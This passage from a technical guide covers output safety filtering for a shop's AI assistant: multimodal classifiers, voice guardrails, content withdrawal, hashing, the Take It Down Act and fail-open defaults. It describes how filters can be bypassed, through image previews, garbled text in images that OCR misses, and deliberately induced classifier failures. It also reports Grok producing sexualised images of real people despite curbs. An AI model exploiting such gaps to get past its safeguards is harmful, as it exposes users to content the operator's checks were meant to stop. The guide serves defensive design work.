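| Prefix cache | Keys and values for the opening of a prompt | No | No | A change to the opening, its images or the model |
| Response cache, exact match | A finished answer | Yes | Often, depending on the gateway | A change to the context, the model, the facts or the filter's policy |
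| Semantic cache | A finished answer, matched by similarity | Yes | Often, depending on the gateway | The same changes, or a new question that needs a different answer |
| Verdict cache | A filter's decision | No | It skips the classifier, but the stored verdict can still block | A change to the content, question, direction, modality or policy version |

A fault in one cache can spread to another. After the recall, the shop's server rechecks each stored answer on its next hit and saves the verdict with the new policy version. If that check uses a verdict cache whose key lacks the version, the cache returns the "allow" from before the recall. The server then saves this old verdict under the new version, and the response cache serves the banned advice until the entry expires. The shop can prevent this by making rechecks bypass the verdict cache, or by deploying the new rule only after both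 caches include the policy version.

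## Check images, speech and video as well as text

Suppose the shop's 5,000 daily images and spoken answers consist of 3,000 spoken answers on its telephone line and 2,000 images, such as a sketch of where to put a heater in a customer's room. The shop's text classifier can check the words of a spoken answer if it receives them as text, but it cannot analyze images or audio.

A service that runs an open image model can't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), an automated pipeline rewrote news captions as requests for harmful pictures and sent them to five open models. People who rated 1,500 of the resulting pictures found harmful content in 89.2% of those for gore prompts, 47.6% for sexual prompts and 43.6% for prompts about stereotypes. Ordinary customers would see far fewer such pictures, because every prompt in the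 study asked for harmful content and some of the models were community versions that bypass content restrictions.

### What a text filter misses

A filter that checks only the text of a chat reply can't detect words drawn in an image, because they exist only as pixels. For example, if a customer asks for a poster of a fan heater, the model might write "Safe to leave on all night" across it.

Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, measured how often filters catch offensive words in generated images. They had five image models draw such words and ran three detectors on the results. One detector used optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in each image, then passed it to Detoxify, a classifier for abusive text. The other two looked for offensive scenes.

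| Image model | OCR and text classifier | Stable Diffusion's filter | Multi-headed detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 90.8% | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| SD3 | 76.4% | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| Infinity | 64.8% | 31.2% | 9.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 60.6% | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| SDXL | 49.7% | 27.5% | 6.6% |

Detoxify flagged all of these words in the prompts, so the misses come from the image generation and the OCR. A small spelling error can hide a word from the classifier even though a person still recognises it. The figures for the weaker models may overstate the danger, because some of their words are probably too garbled for anyone to read. FLUX renders text most accurately, so its 9% miss rate is more worrying.

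If OCR loses 9% of the shop's forbidden phrases and the classifier catches 95% of what it receives, the shop catches about 86% of those phrases. With a model like SDXL, it would catch 47%. A simpler remedy is to have the model draw pictures without words. The filter checks the wording as ordinary text, and the shop's software then prints the approved words on the picture. OCR only has to find words that the model adds anyway.

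Checking the prompt also helps, but the meaning of a phrase can depend on the picture around it, and a prompt filter receives the same words whatever the picture shows. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which names a disease when it appears on a hospital wall but can be offensive beside certain groups of people.

Speech has a similar problem because, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, a transcript discards hostile tone, urgency and background sounds. In a transcript, a sarcastic "Oh sure, leave it on all night" reads as permission. The risk is small for a shop with one calm synthetic voice but greater for a product whose voice can act out characters.

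### Harmless parts with a harmful combination

Suppose the assistant captions a picture "Leave it on all night for a cosy room". The caption may be acceptable if the picture shows an oil radiator in a living room, but it is dangerous if the picture shows a fan heater next to a cot. A text classifier passes the caption, and an image classifier passes both pictures, since neither shows anything forbidden.

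No rule for combining those verdicts can fix this. Let T be the verdict on the text t, and let I be the verdict on the image i. The shop then decides by some rule

decision = F(T(t), I(i))

F receives the same two verdicts for both pictures, "safe" for the picture and "safe" for the caption, so it must release both pictures or block both. Making either classifier more accurate would not help, because each verdict is already correct for the part it covers. A single check has to read the caption and the picture together.

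Safe text and a safe image can produce an unsafe result when combined, a case researchers write as SₜSᵢ → U. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes two test sets that include this case. SIUO contains only such cases, while HoliSafe covers five combinations of safe and unsafe parts.

Giving one model both the image and its caption is necessary but may not be enough. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test made of images and captions that are harmful only together, along with harmless counterparts. The models tested reliably recognised what was in each part but failed to work out why the combination was harmful. Changing the detail that made a pair harmful or harmless had only a weak effect on their verdicts.

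Checking images and text separately can also block harmless answers. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) includes a test on 428 pairs in which the image or the text may look unsafe alone but the combination is harmless. For the shop, this could be a picture of a burning sofa with the caption "Never dry clothes on a heater". If the shop blocked every answer that either classifier flagged, it would lose some useful fire-safety advice.

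The user's request matters as well. *COMIC* (2026) describes a filter that identifies which part of an image the user is asking about and what they want done with it, then judges the two together. A photograph of a heater's warning label is harmless, and so is a request to translate it, but a request to redraw the label without the warning is not. *COMIC* applies this check before the model answers, but an output filter that receives the request can make the same distinction.

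### Convert everything to text, or use a classifier that reads it all?

| Design | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convert images and sound to text, then use the text classifier | One set of rules and one classifier for every route | Loses whatever the conversion leaves out |
| A separate classifier for each modality | Can use the best specialist for each | Cannot judge combined meaning |
| One classifier that reads all modalities | Can judge text, image and sound together | Slower, with few tests on three or more modalities at once |

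Converting pictures and speech to text is the easiest way to keep the routes consistent. If the shop bans advice about a recalled heater at noon, it changes one classifier, and the new rule also applies to pictures and speech through their captions and transcripts. But the filter can only find what the caption mentions. If the captioning model writes "a heater in a child's bedroom" and leaves out the coat hanging over the heater, no later step can detect the coat.

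If the shop uses separate classifiers, it has to update each one to apply the same ban, and the policy version has to record all of them. Otherwise, the shop may block the recalled heater in text but still generate pictures of it.

A single classifier for all modalities can, in principle, avoid both problems. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes one as a function

f(x | G) = (y, c, e)

where x is any mixture of text, images, video and audio, and G is the written policy. The output consists of a verdict y, the violated categories c and an explanation e. Because the policy is an input, one new sentence in it could apply to every modality at once. The explanation also gives a reviewer something to check.

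Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of design on 32 test sets. They trained GuardReasoner-Omni on 181,000 examples to reason briefly in writing before giving a verdict on the prompt and another on the answer. The table shows average F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version and for the best competing filter on each kind of content:

| Content | Prompts: Omni | Prompts: best competitor | Answers: Omni | Answers: best competitor |
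|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0 | 84.3 (Qwen3Guard) | 75.0 | 78.8 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Images | 92.4 | 76.1 (GuardReasoner-VL) | 70.6 | 63.4 (GuardReasoner-VL) |
| Video | 81.2 | 71.3 (GuardReasoner-VL) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Audio | 86.0 | 83.6 (Qwen3-Omni) | 87.8 | 85.6 (Qwen3-Omni) |

The specialist is still slightly better on plain text, so the shop has no reason to replace its text classifier for chat. The large lead on images would probably shrink on the shop's own pictures, because four of the five image datasets in the prompt test also supplied training examples.

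The audio average obscures GuardReasoner-Omni's weak result on MuTox, which contains toxic speech in several languages. It scored only 45.4 there, compared with 100 or very nearly 100 on two other test sets. Zhu and colleagues argue plausibly that transcripts lose important information, but they didn't run a text filter on transcripts of the same recordings, so we can't tell from these scores how much a filter gains by processing the audio directly.

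GuardReasoner-Omni writes an average of 177 tokens before its verdict. At 50 tokens a second, the speed of the shop's own model, that takes about 3.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the shop's text classifier. An earlier version wrote about 280 tokens. The researchers shortened the reasoning, with no loss of accuracy, by penalising long reasoning during training only when both verdicts were correct.

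A 3.5-second check seems acceptable for pictures. Customers already expect to wait for a picture, and checking all 2,000 a day would take just under two hours of computing. The shop should send the filter the customer's question, the picture and its caption together. It should also keep OCR as a separate check until the shop has tested how well the filter reads words in images.

### Video depends on order as well as content

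Suppose the shop wants to generate one-minute clips showing how to set up a heater. A filter built for images can check a clip only as a series of stills. In their comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran each image filter on 16 evenly spaced frames and flagged the video if the filter flagged any frame.

Sixteen frames from a one-minute clip are 3.75 seconds apart. A scene that lasts L seconds includes a sampled frame with probability

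P = min(1, L / g)

where g is the gap between frames. If the coat touches the heater for one second, the filter has only a 27% chance of receiving a frame that shows it. Sampling every second removes this gap, but it needs 60 checks, and false alarms accumulate as they do in streamed text. At a false-positive rate of 1% per frame, 16 frames would flag 15% of harmless clips and 60 frames 45% if the errors were independent.

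Even checking every frame would miss violations that depend on the order of the frames. Suppose a clip shows someone switching on a heater, hanging a coat over it and leaving the room. Played backwards, the same frames show someone coming in, taking the coat away and switching the heater off. A filter that checks each frame separately must give both clips the same result.

A filter that follows the sequence of frames can do better, but the evidence is mixed. On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance recordings, GuardReasoner-Omni had an F1 of 89.9, while two image filters that judged separate frames scored 76.1 (GuardReasoner-VL) and 8.2 (Llama Guard 4). But SafeWatch, a filter built for video, was more accurate than GuardReasoner-Omni on two of the three sets for which its results are available. It scored 96.4% against 89.7% on UCF-Crime and 79.8% against 57.4% on a set of user-made videos. GuardReasoner-Omni's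 F1 was only 57.9 on SafeSora, a text-to-video dataset that is closer to the shop's clips.

Adding audio to text, images and video brings the number of possible combinations to eleven: six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. *Multi2AV-Safety* tests for false alarms with 550 harmless examples, 75 for each pair and 25 for each group of three. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data consists mainly of single modalities and pairs, but a video clip with narration and captions combines three modalities.

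At this level of accuracy, the shop shouldn't generate clips while a customer waits. The setup steps for a given heater are the same for every customer, so the shop can make one clip per model in advance and have an employee watch it with the sound on.

### In speech, the filter has a head start

Generated speech is easier to filter than streamed text in one respect, because the model writes an answer much faster than a voice reads it aloud. The guardrail in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building assistants, uses that extra time. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the guardrail checks the transcript every 100 characters and again when it is complete. If it finds a violation, the SDK cuts off the response, often before the user hears the offending words.

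Suppose the telephone assistant generates text and the classifier checks it at the shop's usual speeds, while the voice speaks about 15 characters a second. The first 100 characters are ready after half a second, and their verdict arrives at 0.8 seconds. By then the caller has heard 12 characters, which is as far as "Yes, you can". In general, the amount heard before the first verdict is

H = s · (c / r + d)

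where s is the speaking rate, c the interval between checks, r the generation rate and d the time one check takes.

After that, the filter gets further ahead of the speech. Suppose a 600-character answer takes 40 seconds to speak and contains bad advice from character 300 to character 360. The check at 400 characters covers all of the advice and returns a verdict after 2.3 seconds. The caller would not hear the advice until 20 seconds into the call, so the shop has nearly 18 seconds to stop it.

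| Interval between checks | First verdict | Heard by then | Checks for 600 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters (default) | 0.8 seconds | 12 characters | 7 |
| 500 characters | 2.8 seconds | 42 characters | 2 |
| Complete transcript only | 3.3 seconds | About 50 characters | 1 |

If the shop delays the voice by 0.8 seconds, the caller hears nothing before the filter's first verdict, and each later verdict arrives well before the words it covers. A delay of 3.3 seconds would let the filter check the whole answer before the caller hears any of it, so the shop could enforce its fire-warning rule on calls too.

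A slower filter also becomes practical. If GuardReasoner-Omni takes 3.5 seconds per check, its first verdict arrives after four seconds, when the caller has heard 60 characters. Later verdicts still arrive in time, as long as several checks can run at once.

This works only if the shop can discard audio that the caller hasn't heard. OpenAI says its server produces audio faster than real time, so many seconds of speech may be waiting on the caller's device when the filter's verdict arrives. With WebRTC, the usual connection for browsers, the SDK clears this audio itself. With a WebSocket connection, the application has to stop playback. If it doesn't, the caller hears the violation and up to 160 characters after it, which is nearly 11 more seconds of speech, even though the log shows that the filter stopped the response.

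On a telephone line, the audio queue may be in equipment that the shop doesn't control. OpenAI's *Realtime agents guide*, which covers the Python version of the SDK, recommends a playback tracker for such cases, so that the system works from what the caller has heard. The shop can also send audio at speaking pace, no more than a second ahead of the voice, so that at most 15 characters can't be withdrawn.

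The speeds are assumptions, so the shop should measure them on its own line. If the transcript arrived at only 45 characters a second, the caller would hear 37 characters before the first verdict. In the Python version, the application also has to listen for the `guardrail_tripped` event, because the SDK does not raise an exception.

Each check in the Python version covers the whole transcript so far, so a phrase split between two checks appears in full in the later one. The transcript of the caller's speech is less reliable. OpenAI warns that it can arrive after the reply has begun and is only a rough guide to what the caller said. So the filter may check "Yes, on the lowest setting" before the transcript of the question arrives. The shop can repeat the check once it does, because the reply will usually still be playing.

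LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a check on the caller's transcribed words before the model responds. This can stop a forbidden request, but it can't catch bad advice in reply to an innocent question, so the shop still needs the output check. The shop should also save the text that each check reads, because the SDK keeps no final transcript of an interrupted response.

### Previews of unfinished pictures

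Some image services send rough previews while the model is still generating the image. If the safety filter checks only the finished image, it runs too late to block anything the customer could already recognize in a preview.

Suppose an image takes 20 seconds to generate, with previews after 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and the filter needs one second to check the finished version. If the violation is recognisable in the second preview, the customer can look at it for 11 seconds before the check finishes, which is long enough to take a screenshot. A preview can also show the whole violation at once, while streamed text reveals it piece by piece.

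The shop should test whether the provider checks each preview before sending it, unless the provider states that it does. If the filter accepts custom rules, the shop can use a harmless object instead of the harmless phrase. For example, it can forbid blue teapots, then request a picture of one with previews switched on. If the teapot appears before the filter blocks the image, previews bypass the filter.

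A service could check every preview before showing it, but a classifier trained on finished images may misjudge a blurred one, just as text classifiers misjudge incomplete answers. Most services would do better to turn previews off and show a progress bar.

### One chatbot with different limits in different places

In January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and some children without their consent. xAI's restrictions depended on where people used Grok.

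On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Reuters' *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026) and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) both reported that the standalone Grok app still made pictures without a subscription. Thubron's *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* (2026) reported that the limit on X stopped only free users who addressed Grok in public replies. Those users could still edit pictures through X's website and app.

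On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Agarwal (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI limits Grok's ability to create images on X after backlash* that the block applied to subscribers too, and that X would also block the generation of such pictures in countries where they were illegal. Matthews (2026) noted in the *Washington Times* that the announcement did not mention the standalone Grok site. A researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics found that the site still produced pictures that Grok on X would not make. Gizmodo could still generate images from a free account through the Grok tab on X.

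| Where people used Grok | After 9 January | After 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies on X | Subscribers only | Subscribers only, with a block on revealing edits of real people |
| Other tools on X's website and app | Open to free accounts | Still open to a free account in Gizmodo's test |
| Standalone site and app | Open to free accounts | Still produced pictures that Grok on X refused |

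Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine of its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed. According to the fuller account in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the chatbot produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January. On 27 and 28 January it did so for 29 of 43, although Grok's public account on X was by then producing fewer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests.

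xAI repeatedly answered Reuters with the sentence "Legacy Media Lies", and neither xAI nor X addressed detailed questions. The company's announcement claimed zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, and that he knew of no naked images of minors made with Grok.

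Outsiders can't tell whether xAI ran different filters in each place or the same filter with different settings. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow whom Landers, Cuevas and Craig interviewed for PBS, said she couldn't see Grok's internal safety systems. The subscription rule limited who could ask for a picture, whatever the picture showed, so it was not an output filter. Reuters used different prompts in its two tests, so the fall from 82% to 67% doesn't prove that xAI improved anything between them.

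The British regulator, Ofcom, published *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* on 14 October 2026. The update says that the company, now called SpaceXAI, restricted the standalone service around the time Ofcom opened its investigation in January. These restrictions were meant to stop people from generating or viewing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom's account is hard to reconcile with Reuters' results from late January, unless the restrictions came later, applied only in some places or often failed. SpaceXAI has since also blocked pornographic images on the standalone service for people with British IP addresses.

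Ofcom has not decided yet whether X broke the law. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots.

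## Withdraw content that has already been released

Some violations are found only after users have received them. An asynchronous filter may flag an answer seconds too late, a customer may report one the next morning, or the shop may change its rules so that earlier answers violate them. An answer flagged within seconds is usually on one screen and in few other places, but after a rule change the shop may have to find a month's worth of copies.

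Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer she can leave a certain heater on overnight, and the response cache serves the same answer to 100 more customers before the manufacturer recalls the heater. The answer is now in 101 customers' histories, with a different message number in each. The shop can find every copy only if it assigned the text a content identifier when the model wrote it and recorded that identifier with each delivery.

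The model will also have recommended the heater with different wording. Rechecking 30 days of fresh answers, about 2.1 million, would take 175 hours of classifier time. If the shop first searches for conversations that mention the heater, and these contain 1% of the answers, the recheck would take under two hours. The shop should search whole conversations because many answers just call the heater "it".

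### Where the copies are

| Copy | How to withdraw it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Send the app a message to replace the text | Text on a device that is offline |
| Saved history | Delete by content identifier | Backups |
| Conversation context | Replace the answer with a marker | Summaries and quotations |
| Response cache | Delete by identifier or hash, or purge by policy version | A second entry for the same answer |
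| Content delivery network | Purge by address or tag | Copies in browsers |
| Shared link | Disable the link | Search results and link previews |
| File | Delete it and let its signed address expire | Downloaded copies |
| Log | Delete the text, but keep the identifier and verdict | Exported logs |
| Downstream application | Send a withdrawal notice with the identifier | Anything the application has already done |

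The order of the work matters because some of these copies can recreate others. If the shop purges a picture from its content delivery network (a set of servers that keep copies close to users) but leaves the original in place, the next visitor's request makes the network fetch it again. A safer order is:

1. Add the identifier to a list of withdrawn content that every server checks before releasing anything.
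2. Tell open apps to remove the content.
3. Delete the originals and the response cache entries, then purge the delivery network.
4. Clean up histories, conversations, files and logs, and notify other applications.

The list also prevents withdrawn answers from returning when someone restores a backup.

### The screen and the saved history

Server-sent events cannot retract text, so the app needs its own redaction event containing the content identifier, and code to replace the text on the page. An offline phone will miss the event. When it reconnects, the app should check which answers the shop has withdrawn before displaying the history.

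Microsoft recommends this kind of redaction for applications that use Azure's asynchronous filter. An application could use the positions in the filter's results to remove only the flagged part, but Microsoft describes them as coarse, so replacing the whole answer is simpler and safer. Azure also returns status 200 when the filter stops an answer partway, so the application has to check for the finish reason "content_filter". Otherwise, it will save the partial answer to the customer's history as a normal one.

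The notice that replaces the text depends on the harm. For a leaked card number, it should include as little detail as possible. For the heater, correcting the advice matters more than deleting it, because a customer who followed it may have the heater running in her bedroom. The shop should tell her about the recall and ask her to unplug the heater, and should also email her if she has closed the app.

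### The conversation the model reads next

A chat service usually sends the earlier messages to the model again with each new question. If the shop removes the heater advice from the screen but not from those messages, the model may repeat it or build on it. But if the shop also deletes it from the messages, with no note that it was removed, the customer's next question, "And in the nursery?", has nothing to refer to, and the model may guess what it means.

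The server can avoid both problems by replacing the answer with a short marker, such as "The shop withdrew this answer because the manufacturer has recalled the heater. Do not recommend it." The marker should give the reason without repeating the withdrawn text. The server also has to remove the answer from any summary of the conversation, from stored reasoning and tool results, and from the model provider's copy of the conversation if it keeps one. The customer may have quoted the answer in her own message, so the filter still has to check the next reply.

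### Caches, links and files

The recall changed the policy, so the policy version stored with each cached answer triggers a recheck. A late verdict or a customer's report doesn't change the policy, so the cached answer still appears valid and the shop has to delete it by identifier or hash. The shop also has to delete the "allow" from the verdict cache. If the classifier made the original mistake, the server should block the exact text by its hash until someone corrects the classifier.

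Pictures and files often have signed web addresses, which include an expiry time and a signature. The server computes the signature from the file's path, the expiry time and a secret key, so users can't extend the expiry time. Suppose each address lasts ten minutes and the app requests a new one whenever a customer opens a picture. To withdraw the picture, the shop stops issuing addresses, and the last one expires within ten minutes. This works only if the delivery network checks the signature on every request. If only the shop's own server checks it, the network may keep serving its copy for as long as its cache settings allow, perhaps a day. The network may also store a separate copy for each signed address, so it is better to purge by a tag attached to the picture than by address.

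A shared link should point to the stored answer rather than a snapshot, so that withdrawing the answer also empties the linked page. In its logs, the shop has to balance deletion against the need to investigate. It can usually delete the text and keep the identifier, hash, verdict and policy version, along with the list of recipients so that it can contact affected customers.

The shop can't remove a screenshot, a downloaded file or text that a customer has copied elsewhere. It also can't undo a tool call. If the assistant has emailed the advice, the shop can only send a correction, and if the assistant has ordered the recalled heater, someone has to cancel the order.

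### What DeepSeek's deletions achieved

In January 2025, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek deleted answers while users were reading them. ETV Bharat's *DeepSeek Faces Self-Censorship Issues When Asked About China* recounts a case from the Guardian in which a user asked about free speech in China. The chatbot gave detailed reasoning and examples, then replaced them with an apology. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre, Then Gets Caught* describes a similar reversal in Futurism. These deletions were political censorship rather than safety measures, but a safety filter that acts after release has the same limits, because users may have already read the content.

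Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, apparently a copy of an Ars Technica article, describes a test in which the chatbot displayed its full reasoning and a full answer to a question about protests in Tibet, then replaced them with a refusal. The refusal came too late to hide the answer, and when the testers asked the same question in a new chat, they got a complete answer that stayed on the screen.

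The deletions also removed harmless text. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a report written after July 2025, describes a request to a chatbot for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the entire list vanished as soon as the chatbot began to write the name of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the peace prize.

DeepSeek was still deleting answers in August 2025, when MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the chatbot had erased a long answer about a protest in China. The group, a conservative US advocacy organisation, nevertheless quoted several phrases from that answer. Removing an answer from the page helps with people who read slowly or come back later, but not with those who have kept a copy. The visible deletion also attracted press coverage. A shop that withdraws heater advice should explain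 why, since customers will notice and may otherwise assume the worst.

### Finding copies of a picture

A service can use an identifier to find only the copies that it made itself. If a user saves a picture and uploads it again, the new file has a new identifier, so the service has to recognise the picture from its content.

With an exact hash, such as SHA-256, a match means two files are identical, so the service can safely act on it automatically. But resizing an image or saving it in another format changes the bytes and therefore the hash, even if the change is invisible.

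A perceptual hash describes what the picture looks like. One simple kind shrinks it to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records for each neighbouring pair in a row whether the left square is brighter. This gives 64 bits. A resized copy changes few of them, so the service counts the differing bits, D, and treats two pictures as copies if D is no more than a threshold t. If unrelated pictures had random, independent bits, the chance of a false match would be

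P(D ≤ t) = (C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, t)) / 2⁶⁴

where C(64, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 64. A platform that compares 1,000 withdrawn pictures with a million stored ones makes a billion comparisons:

| Bits that may differ | Chance of a false match | False matches expected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | Almost none |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 15 | 1 in 82,000 | About 12,000 |

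Raising the threshold finds more altered copies but quickly produces too many false matches. Real pictures also vary much less than random bits. The shop's collection is full of white heaters against plain walls, many of which would match each other at a threshold of 10. A perceptual hash can also miss copies, such as heavily cropped ones.

A sensible arrangement is to remove exact matches automatically and have a person check perceptual matches. Either kind of hash also lets the service delete the picture and still recognise it if it reappears.

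### The Take It Down Act

American law requires platforms to look for copies of intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. The Take It Down Act (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 12*) became law on 19 May 2025, and its duties for platforms took effect a year later. A platform that receives a valid removal request must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most. In the same period it must "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". Weekends count towards the 48 hours, so a request that arrives on Friday evening is due by Sunday evening.

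The request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it is not consensual. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces these duties, can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. Its guidance for businesses says that victims do not have to report duplicates separately. The FTC suggests using hashes to keep removed images from reappearing. It also suggests sharing the hashes with StopNCII.org for adults and a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for minors, which help other platforms block the same images.

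Neither the law nor the guidance settles which copies count as identical. Matching exact hashes would satisfy a literal reading, but it would leave up resized copies that harm the victim just as much. The law firm Orrick noted in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (June 2026) that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is also unclear. A platform that uses only exact hashes is therefore taking a legal risk.

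It is also unclear whether the removal duties cover AI-generated pictures. The criminal part of the Act distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but the removal duties mention only the first. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that a court could therefore exclude forgeries from the duties. A court could also include them, since the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The second reading seems more natural, and the FTC follows it.

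The duties apply to services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, a category that almost certainly includes X but not a shop that sells heaters. A standalone chatbot is harder to classify. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* notes that the Act does not define "primarily", and a picture that only the requesting user can see may not count as published. The operator of a chatbot with a public gallery would have more reason to assume that the duties apply.

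According to Orrick, the FTC wrote to at least 15 companies on 11 May 2026, reminding them of the deadline. When enforcement began on 19 May, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) reported in July that the FTC had then sent warning letters to several platforms it did not name. The Justice Department has also obtained a conviction under the Act's criminal provisions, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. In November, Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) described the law as in full effect.

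It is not yet known whether removal reduces harm. Cuevas (2026) reported in *It's Too Soon To Tell* that both supply of and demand for AI-generated intimate images grew in 2025, after Congress had made publishing them a crime. This growth came before platforms' removal duties began, so it is little evidence of whether removal works.

Critics expect platforms to remove too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the law has no safeguards against bad-faith requests and that small sites will not have time to check claims within 48 hours. The EFF also expects platforms to use automated filters that flag lawful material such as news reporting. The Congressional Research Service also reports the complaint that the person who posted an image cannot challenge its removal.

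The incentives support this criticism. The Act protects platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith when the facts make it apparent that its publication was unlawful, even if it turns out to have been lawful. If a platform thinks there is only a 1% chance that a request is genuine, and that ignoring a genuine one would certainly bring the full penalty, ignoring the request has an expected cost of about $531, far more than a single post earns. The actual risk is smaller, because the FTC has to show that the platform failed to comply reasonably. But the platform loses almost nothing by removing a lawful post, so it has little reason to examine doubtful requests closely.

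A platform can reduce this harm by making withdrawal reversible. It can immediately hide the reported image from everyone, keep a sealed copy for a short time and let the person who posted it appeal. The Act's protection from liability covers "disabling of access" as well as removal, so hiding the image first is probably safe. Images that may show a minor fall under separate criminal laws, and a platform should get legal advice before keeping any copies.

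## Decide what happens when a check fails, and test every route

A filter that runs on every route can still fail to return a result, for example because the classifier is down when the shop's assistant finishes an answer about a heater. The service must then either fail open, releasing the answer unchecked, or fail closed, withholding it.

### How a check fails

Many failures happen between the gateway and the classifier. The classifier may be unreachable, take longer than the gateway will wait, or reply with something the gateway can't read as a verdict. It may also refuse the request because the shop has exceeded a rate limit, which is called throttling. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* explains that a checking model set up by a user runs under its owner's identity, so the checks also fail if the owner loses access to the model.

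A check can also fail because the content contains bytes that the gateway can't decode or is too large for the buffer. Word lists and patterns that run inside the gateway never time out, but they can't check text that the gateway failed to decode.

The timeout determines how many slow checks count as failures. MuleSoft's gateway, which can call Amazon's filter, waits five seconds by default. Databricks allows two attempts of 15 seconds each, so a customer could wait half a minute for an error message. The shop's classifier usually takes 0.3 seconds, so two seconds seems a reasonable limit. But if 1% of checks take longer than two seconds, 1,000 deliveries a day get no verdict.

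### Release or withhold?

Suppose the classifier is down for an hour. The shop makes about 4,200 deliveries in that time, and about four contain violations. Failing open releases all four, while failing closed stops them but also withholds nearly 4,200 harmless answers, or about 1,000 for every violation.

Let π be the share of deliveries that contain a violation and λ the cost of releasing one, measured in withheld harmless answers. Failing open costs λ · π per delivery and failing closed costs 1 − π, so failing closed is cheaper when

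λ > (1 − π) / π

If one delivery in a thousand contains a violation, λ has to exceed 999. Advice that could start a fire probably exceeds that threshold, but a rude remark doesn't.

TrueFoundry argues for failing open, so that an application stays available when its filter provider has problems. Databricks argues for failing closed, because a brief fault in the checking model must not let content bypass a safety policy. The calculation above favours failing open too much, because it assumes that violations are no more common during failures than at other times. Long or unusual answers are more likely to cause failures, and people who want forbidden output have a reason to cause them deliberately.

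The shop can withhold fewer answers by running a backup classifier, which Databricks can switch to automatically when the main one is throttled or returns a server error. The shop can also keep serving exact cache hits that have a current stored verdict, because they don't need the classifier. The gateway's own patterns can still block card numbers. For everything else, the assistant can apologise and link to the heater's manual. With these measures in place, the shop should fail closed, especially for emails and tool calls, which it can't take back.

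### What products do by default

If Cloudflare's classifier doesn't respond, the gateway blocks the request when the operator has set at least one category of harm to "block". If the operator has only asked for violations to be flagged, the gateway lets the request through unevaluated. This is sensible, since an operator who didn't intend to block anything loses only a log entry.

Azure OpenAI fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns status 200. The only sign that filtering didn't happen is an error object in the filter results.

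AISIX used to let a request through when a remote filter was unavailable, unless the operator had chosen otherwise. Since version 0.11.0, it blocks by default. Remote filters have a separate setting for responses, which also defaults to blocking. *Guardrail Behavior* warns that the upgrade also affects keyword and personal-data filters, which used to ignore the `fail_open` setting. If it was already set to "true", those filters start releasing content the gateway can't read as soon as the operator upgrades.

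AISIX also fails closed when a stream exceeds its buffer, which holds 262,144 bytes by default. That is enough for over 20 minutes of plain text at the shop's speed. But if the limit also counts the JSON around the text, and each token arrives in an event of about 250 bytes, the shop's 5,000-character comparison would need 312,500 bytes, which is over the limit. The shop should test its longest answer before relying on the default.

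The table adds TrustGuard, a filter from NeuralTrust, and the filter described in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*.

| Product | If the filter gives no verdict | Also worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Blocks if any category is set to "block", otherwise proceeds | Streams on the REST API, which it never blocks |
| Azure OpenAI (Microsoft) | Releases the answer with status 200 | Where the error appears |
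| AISIX (*Guardrail Behavior*) | Blocks, since version 0.11.0 | Old `fail_open` settings |
| Databricks, beta | Blocks | Log mode, which lets failures pass silently |
| MuleSoft | Rejects the request with status 503 | Streamed responses, which it never checks |
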